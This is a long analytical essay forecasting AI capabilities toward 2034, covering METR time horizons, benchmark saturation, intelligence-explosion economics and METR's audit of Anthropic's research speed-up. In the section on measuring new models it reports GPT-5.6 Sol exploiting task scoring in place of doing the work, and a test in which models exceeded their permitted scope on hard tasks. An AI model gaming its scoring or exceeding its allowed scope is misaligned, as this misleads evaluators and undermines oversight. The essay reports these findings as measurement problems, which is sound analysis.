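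A work-year is also a demanding standard. METR counts a task as long only if people cannot easily split it up, so processing a thousand one-hour claims counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Hardly anyone at the insurer ever does a single task that takes 2,000 hours. Newman remarks that most jobs need little planning more than a month ahead. The 50% horizon would reach a month of work in mid-2027 at the faster pace or spring 2028 at the slower one.

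If growth in inputs slowed, the later date would slip more than the earlier one. Suppose horizons follow effective compute, and after 2028 compute grows only 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 1.5-fold. The 80% date at the four-month pace would slip from 2029 to about 2030, because most of the doublings would come before the slowdown. At the seven-month pace, it would slip from 2031 to about 2038.

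The slowdown might also come from AI training itself. *METR Time Horizons*, a post arguing that horizons now grow tenfold a year, expects the pace to drop in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of companies' compute, so they could increase it much faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a sizable share, it can grow only as fast as the total. This is good reason to doubt that an 89-day doubling time will last into the 2030s, but even at the older pace, horizons would still reach a work-year before 2034.

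### Measuring the newest models

The starting value is the least certain part of the calculation because it is at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. To find a model's 50% point, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that estimates above that length are unreliable. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models had nearly saturated even the enlarged set.

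*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein on the result for Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the preceding months was real. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that discourages extreme shapes in a fitted curve. The correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The January values in the series above predate this correction.

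Cheating has become a larger problem than any of these. METR's June 2026 estimate of the time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it treated runs in which the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. The few longest tasks determine the top of the curve, so reclassifying a handful of runs can greatly change the estimate. OpenAI may have reduced the problem since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results from the company's own test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when facing a hard or impossible task. The rate was 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and 0% for GPT-6 Astra, but this improvement may not carry over to METR's tasks.

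The uncertainty in these measurements affects the forecast dates less than the choice of doubling time does. Going from the bottom of Mythos Preview's range to the top changes the forecast by 2.7 doublings, or 11 months at the recent pace, and the full range for GPT-5.6 Sol changes it by about 18 months. Replacing a four-month doubling time with a seven-month one moves the 80% date by 28 months.

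In November METR published a new set of measurements, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the tasks are far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

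### The capabilities index and the beaten benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, provides a check that does not depend on METR's long tasks. Epoch AI scored GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. That series covers only one company's models.

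Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. These rates are close to the recent pace on METR's tasks, but they are only partly independent evidence because the rule comes from the models METR tested. Still, the steady rise in the ECI through 2026 makes it less likely that the recent horizons are mostly noise, and the ECI shows no sign so far of the predicted slowdown.

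AI models' scores on individual benchmarks have risen quickly. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI later corrected errors in the problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation built this benchmark from unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of the game.

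Newman had used an earlier version, ARC-AGI-2, to show that models that could write complex programs still failed puzzles people solve in minutes. He was right at the time, but such examples go out of date in a year or so. The saturated tests mainly make it unwise to base a late date for automating a firm on something current models cannot do, but they do not establish a date themselves.

### Is a task's length a real quantity?

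In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argue that the vertical axis of METR's chart makes little sense, because how long a task takes people depends on many things unrelated to its difficulty for a machine. The time needed to count the words in a passage, for example, depends on the passage's length. One could assemble a set of counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that take 20 minutes, and GPT-4 might get half of each right. A four-minute horizon for GPT-4 would then reflect METR's choice of tasks more than the model's ability. Marcus and Davis add that the chart can't be used to predict which particular problems AI will solve next.

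A different choice of tasks could change the level of the time horizons without changing their doubling time. If it made every horizon five times longer, the trend line would move up and keep its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested something similar by allowing for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

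He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, their times would understate how hard those tasks are, and the slope itself would be wrong. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people.

The record of predictions also counts against dismissing the chart. Its trend line was a poor guide to the exact number, but it underestimated progress, while critics had feared it would overestimate it. Extending METR's seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 would have given a horizon of just under four hours in April 2026, when Mythos Preview reached at least 16. Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar mistake. In January 2026 she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, which was already somewhat above the long-run trend, and by early March she thought it much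 too conservative.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Even a stable trend on METR's tasks would be of limited use for predicting dates if AI improved more slowly at other work. Newman thinks progress may vary between kinds of work, just as the prices of transistors, solar panels and wind turbines all fell as production grew, but at very different rates. Marcus and Davis suspect that software is ahead because its results are easy to verify.

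METR replies that the trend looks similar in other domains. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to benchmarks in areas such as self-driving and operating ordinary computer programs, and found exponential growth there too, although horizon lengths differed widely and the data were weaker. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon on the insurer's fraud investigations is a hundredth of its horizon on software but grows at the same rate, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years at the recent pace and four at the older one.

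Those benchmarks were mostly tidy. METR scored its tasks from 0 to 16 for messiness, meaning features such as unclear feedback or missing information. The trend was much the same for the messier tasks, but as Newman points out, the average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin notes that the tasks also involve no other people or agents, and that few of them penalize mistakes.

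METR's November tests included somewhat messier tasks, and models did badly on them. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Models therefore still lack some kinds of judgment, but one round of tests isn't enough to tell how fast they are gaining it.

Naam thinks data from inside AI companies settles the matter. He calculates that on real tasks, models reach 80% success only on work that takes a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer. Some of the gap is already understood, because METR's contractors are new to each project and someone who knew it might finish up to ten times faster. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew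 much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports him only in part. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on those needing four to eight. A logistic curve through each month's two points puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The same curves put the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, almost no growth. This is a rough calculation from two points per curve, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given the agents different work as the models improved.

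If the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work started at 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubled every four months, it would reach a work-year in early 2031. If it doubled every seven months, it would get there in spring 2034, too late to show up in that year's output. If it kept growing at the pace seen over those seven months in 2026, it would take until about 2047. But seven months is a short time to judge from, and METR's own 80% horizon went through a similar lull. It was 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about the same as for older models, and reached three hours with Mythos Preview less than five months later.

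## How automated AI research could speed itself up, and where it could stall

People did most of the research behind the trends in algorithms and time horizons. If AI systems take over that research, each improvement in AI would also make them better at it, and progress could speed up without new chips. But researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, and each later one takes more work. The mathematician I. J. Good was therefore too certain when he argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

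Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask which of these forces would be stronger if AI took over all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. If the feedback were stronger, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, which could happen fast because nobody would have to build a factory first.

### The feedback loop

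Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, roughly the useful work a company gets from a given amount of computing. R is the research input, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ describes how strongly progress responds to more research at any one time. It is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1 and research input stays the same, each doubling of A halves the growth rate.

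While people do the research, a company can keep progress steady only by hiring more of them. Once AI does the research on fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. R then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

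Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If β is 1, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last at r = 1.2, and 1.23 times as long at r = 0.7. If the first doubling takes a month, the tenth takes about nine days at r = 1.2 and about six and a half months at r = 0.7.

Setting β to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple but exaggerates the difference. At r = 1.2 it makes λ equal to 1.2, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a much lower λ of 0.3, so doubling the AI labor speeds up research by 23%. Their central estimate of r is also 1.2, which makes β 0.25, and each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last.

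| r | Ten doublings if β = 1 | Ten doublings if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.8 months | 8.6 months |
| 1.0 | 10 months | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 30 months | 15 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. With the weaker response, whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1 makes little difference over those ten doublings.

If r stayed above 1 indefinitely, the shrinking doubling times would add up to a finite total, so software would become infinitely good on a particular date. With β = 1, r = 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, that date would be less than eight months away. Real software can't improve without limit, because any task needs some minimum of computation.

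Davidson and Houlden use the human brain as a starting point for estimating how far away the limits are. They estimate that 30 years of human learning takes about 10^24 operations and assume that training the first AI able to replace researchers will take 10^28. Training could therefore in principle become 10,000 times more efficient if AI learned as efficiently as a person. It could improve further still, since people study for only part of the day, from material of uneven quality, and their nerve signals travel slowly. Davidson and Houlden estimate a total of 6 to 16 tenfold improvements but admit that much of this is guesswork.

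In their model, r falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit. Software would keep improving after that, but more and more slowly.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from history. If software has improved and research input has grown, both at steady rates, the extra effort must have just offset the rising difficulty, and r equals software's growth rate divided by that of research input. In one measure of software progress, OpenAI found that image-recognition programs in 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing that equally good ones needed in 2012. Eth and Davidson compared such gains in several areas of software with growth in the number of researchers, and concluded that software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

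*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists its own estimate alongside the earlier ones, three of which come from Epoch AI's researchers.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
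| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the 2025 language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1. The data are also poor. Researchers usually measure effort by headcount, although the compute available for experiments was also growing. If some of the progress attributed to people came from new chips, AI researchers working without new chips would achieve less than the estimates imply.

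Davidson and Houlden try to correct for this and several other differences between the past and an AI-run laboratory. They start from an older Epoch AI figure for computer vision.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None: training efficiency against number of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, better prompts and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
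| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger computers to invent new methods for | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first figure is a measurement. Every adjustment changes r by more than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so another careful person could work through the same list and get a value below 1. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this by giving a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

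Tadepalli, who works at the research organization GovAI, makes the more basic objection that the standard equation treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much research a chip does on tasks AI can already perform, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks AI can perform at all. Each has its own returns, and he shows that an explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, while improving capability alone means the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

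He finds that the computation needed for a given result has fallen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, which puts the efficiency returns at 1.07. He estimates the capability returns at 3.45, using the growth of METR's time horizons and the lengths of METR's tasks. He calculates from the task lengths that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. That figure is doubtful because METR's tasks are tidier than real research and may have a different mix of lengths.

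When Tadepalli drew each input at random from its plausible range, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The most useful input to measure is the rate of efficiency progress, because knowing its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all his other inputs together. His plausible range for that rate is 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year.

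### Would AI researchers run out of compute?

If better software doubles the number of AI researchers while the chips stay the same, each one has half as much compute for testing ideas. Many skeptics think this would stop the feedback loop early.

The objection depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity formula:

R = [½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

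K is compute for experiments, L is research labor, whether human or AI, and the halves give them equal weight. σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to:

R = 1 / (½/K + ½/L)

If K and L both start at 1, R is also 1. If L then grows without limit while K stays at 1, the term ½/L approaches zero and R approaches 2, so an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would only double the research input. Most of that gain comes early, since ten times the labor raises R to about 1.8. The table shows how much the result depends on σ.

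| Elasticity σ | Research input with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the feedback loop depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, only labor's share of λ counts, which makes the condition harder to meet. If σ is below 1, research input eventually stops rising and growth slows, unless β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1, so their results would not hold if it were much lower.

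Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If compute is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have shifted their spending toward compute, and they did. The estimate of σ was 2.58, well above the level needed for an explosion.

But a chip-hour now covers less of an experiment, because the models under study have grown. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore counts how many experiments a company could run on models nearly as large as its largest. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, yet companies spent more on them, as if researchers could not replace them. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra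 researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same 27 yearly observations support both sides. The second version better fits how researchers describe their work, but it depends more on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. The two figures may be based on different classifications of spending, but the −0.10 estimate deserves little weight.

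The main reply to the compute objection is that better researchers would need fewer or smaller experiments. They could discard bad ideas before testing them, find errors before wasting a run, and predict from small trials how a large model will behave. If trials using a thousandth of the compute are informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them in place of one full-sized run. Human researchers already do all of this, so it helps the feedback loop only if AI becomes better at it than they are and keeps improving.

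Eth and Davidson add that algorithmic progress reduces the compute that experiments need. This is true of experiments on a model of fixed ability, but not of full-sized experiments, because a company uses its efficiency gains to make the full-sized model better.

Davidson and Houlden reply that the number of full-sized experiments a company can run has not risen in the past either, because models grew along with compute. Researchers still made rapid progress, and the historical estimates of r already reflect that constraint. Davidson and Houlden therefore lower r only from 4 to 3 to account for limited compute.

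Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, guessed that with a tenth of the compute they would progress about 40% more slowly. In the formula with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, a tenth of the compute would cut research input by 82%, which would slow progress by considerably more than 40% even after allowing for duplicated work. The researchers evidently think they depend less on compute than the formula implies, although nobody has tested their guess.

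Even perfectly chosen experiments would not help if better algorithms work only on bigger computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones. In the paper's extreme case, improvements stop having any effect once they outrun the available training compute. However, researchers may have found large-scale methods simply because their employers kept buying larger computers, and with a fixed stock of chips they would have looked for other methods.

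### Judgment, training time and data

Choosing experiments well takes research judgment, which researchers usually call taste. It includes knowing which questions are worth asking and which surprising results are probably bugs. AI has not yet clearly shown this ability, and the best answer to the compute objection depends on it.

If AI lacked research judgment, progress would be limited even if AI did everything else. Suppose AI performs 90% of research tasks at no cost, so people can spend ten times as many hours on the remaining tenth. If no task can substitute for another, total research rises at most tenfold. In Tadepalli's model, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, the limit is a hundredfold. Both limits are optimistic estimates, because they assume that staff who used to write code would choose research directions as well as the people who already did so.

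The evidence on AI's research judgment is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. They also cite a study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly, and another in which AI attempted research on its own and showed weak taste and execution. Models also failed when METR asked them to design useful evaluations. AI seems to be better at choosing between two options than at finding a good one, which is the harder part of running a laboratory.

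If so, automated research will speed up some kinds of progress much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are quick to check, such as making a model run faster on existing chips. Those gains are limited, because code that already achieves half of a chip's maximum speed can only get twice as fast. Similarly, if two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, making that one free would only halve the total. They call the likely result a "growth spurt", an acceleration that looks self-sustaining until the parts AI hasn't improved limit it.

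Training time is a weaker obstacle. If a new model takes three months to train, a company can train only four generations a year, however good its ideas are. But it can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. In a variant of their forecasting model, Davidson and Houlden required training runs to halve in length every time progress doubled in speed. This raised the number of software doublings needed to double the pace of progress from five to about six, and changed their forecasts by no more than two percentage points. Companies can also improve a finished model's tools, prompts and fine-tuning without retraining it from scratch.

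*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats such delays more generally. Its model has three parts: how much a better AI raises research productivity, how fast the frontier gets harder to advance, and how long an improvement takes to lead to better research. If that delay is long, even a strong feedback loop can take a while to speed up progress noticeably, so a year without visible acceleration would be weak evidence that the loop is failing.

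Data could be a more serious limit. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Some improvements to data, such as filtering junk out of web pages, can be made only once. AI could take over other data work, including designing practice problems for reinforcement learning, at least where software can check the answers.

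### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive research becomes each time AI improves by one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), and whether that gain is enough to produce the next point. This approach doesn't require knowing exactly how labor, chips and AI combine.

In Epoch AI's data, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a gain of about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If better algorithms work as well as more compute, gaining one point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues set r, the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research input, at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. A 15% improvement in efficiency then requires about 15% more research input. AI progress can therefore sustain its own acceleration if each ECI point raises research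 productivity by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point increase in a model's score currently raises productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding tools had no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the reported fourfold gain is too high, and the effect on total research must be smaller still because labor is only one input.

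Cunningham and colleagues are probably right that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but their conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Their figure of threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, and they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth for all methods together. If the true figure were above about sevenfold and everything else stayed the same, 9% would be enough. Tadepalli found that this growth rate matters most. The loop is also getting stronger, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because each recent generation of models has helped researchers more than the one before.

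### What automated research could do to the date

For a forecast that ends in 2034, the initial speed-up matters more than whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company replacing each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In a survey, five AI researchers guessed that this would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of 2 to 20. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it would make software progress 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32.

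Holding compute fixed, they estimate a 60% chance that such a company would then make more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. With their central values, their equations give 3.2 years. The table shows the result for a smaller jump and for lower returns. Each figure is the progress that software alone would produce in the first year, measured in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace.

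| Initial jump in software progress | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Eightfold | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| Twofold | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |

Continued growth in compute would add about half a year to each figure. An explosion that dies out after an eightfold jump still produces more progress than a self-sustaining one that starts with a twofold jump. The compute objection therefore matters most for 2034, because a low σ limits the size of the jump. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, research input could at most double, and even the bottom row would be optimistic.

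Suppose someone expects AI to be able to do most of the insurer's work at the end of 2036 and AI research to be fully automated at the end of 2032. In the strongest case in the table, the date for the insurer's work would move to early 2034, and in the weakest it would hardly move. Someone who already expects the capability in 2030, or who expects automated research only after 2034, can ignore the feedback loop when estimating whether the capability will arrive by 2034.

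Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody stops the automated researchers to check what they are doing, which looks optimistic after the pauses of 2026. But a company with better AI would also earn more and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this feedback loop separately, and it could speed up progress even if r is below 1.

All these figures assume that progress in AI research brings equal progress in everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrower acceleration is more likely at first. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, proving theorems and writing software while its ability to investigate a suspicious insurance claim improves at the old pace. The feedback loop depends only on the first set of skills. But progress in those skills could also speed up progress in others if, for example, an automated researcher found a way for models to learn from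 a few examples on the job, much as a new claims investigator does.

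## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

AI can speed up research long before it can replace researchers. If it already saves them a lot of time, AI companies should be improving their models faster than before, and the first signs should appear in unreleased models. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026).

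METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. According to Zvi's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), they saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

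Anthropic could remove anything non-public before publication. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on the removed material.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

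Zvi thinks METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations are unsure how to combine it. Publishing that evidence might therefore not settle the argument.

### The size of the speed-up

METR's main public measurement is the 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. The central figure of 1.9 means Anthropic made about two years of progress in one year.

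From this and the confidential evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Their estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and they were less sure about broader ones.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in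 the private version.

The difference matters because Anthropic has tied safety commitments to this threshold. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring its internal AI development closely, by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had already become less confident that it was below the threshold, because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further gains. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

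Two further estimates come from Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. Zvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 1.7 from the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 and explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

METR's result also depends on how it analyzes the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other reasonable methods give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

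| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | below 2 |
| Anthropic's August risk report, private version | just below 2 |
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
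| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The 2034 forecast depends heavily on which figure in this range is right. Suppose someone who knew only the older trends expected AI to be able to do most of the insurer's work by the end of 2036, ten years from now. If progress stays twice as fast as those trends, the ten years become five and the date moves to the end of 2031. At 1.4 times the old pace it moves to early 2034, and at 1.1 times only to early 2036. A forecaster who extrapolates the recent four-month doubling of time horizons has probably already counted much of this acceleration.

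### One jump or a lasting change

The scores of Anthropic's released models also fit a simpler explanation, in which Claude Mythos Preview was a single large jump and progress otherwise continued at the old pace. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it calculated that its best models had been gaining 13.6 AECI points a year up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, but Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above it. Adding a jump of 5.8 points to a normal year's 13.6 makes progress that year look 1.4 times as fast, even if the underlying pace hasn't changed.

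The unreleased models make this explanation much less likely. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express, and with them METR's trend line rises by about 29 points a year. A single jump of 5.8 points can't account for that, but a jump followed by a smaller acceleration might. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's chart and shows that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the data quite well. If that reading is right, 1.63 is the better figure for a forecast, because the jump may not recur.

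The speed-up may also be overstated because the baseline may be too low. Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year is 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15, but METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate for a company in Anthropic's position was 18, the speed-up falls to 1.6.

Some of Anthropic's acceleration may also have come from catching up with rivals, which would explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies. Epoch AI's index, which covers the whole industry, shows no comparable change. But Epoch AI can only score models that companies make available, so a speed-up that began inside the companies this year might not appear in its index until 2027.

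The AECI also favors tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate progress on work such as the insurer's fraud investigations.

METR also gives reasons why its estimate might be too low. The most interesting is that some of the growth rates it examined had recently risen again. If the speed-up is still growing, an average over the past year would understate the current pace. Progress could also speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks, and AI's effect on real work has sometimes grown faster than the AECI.

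Anthropic is probably improving its models substantially faster than before, at least on tasks whose results can be checked. A twofold speed-up across the industry is much less certain.

### How staff can be 12 times as productive when progress is only twice as fast

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They had reported about half that gain a few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5. Even if accurate, these answers would be compatible with AI research moving roughly twice as fast as it would without AI.

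Part of the reason is that researchers also need compute for experiments. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, this appears as a formula that Tadepalli takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

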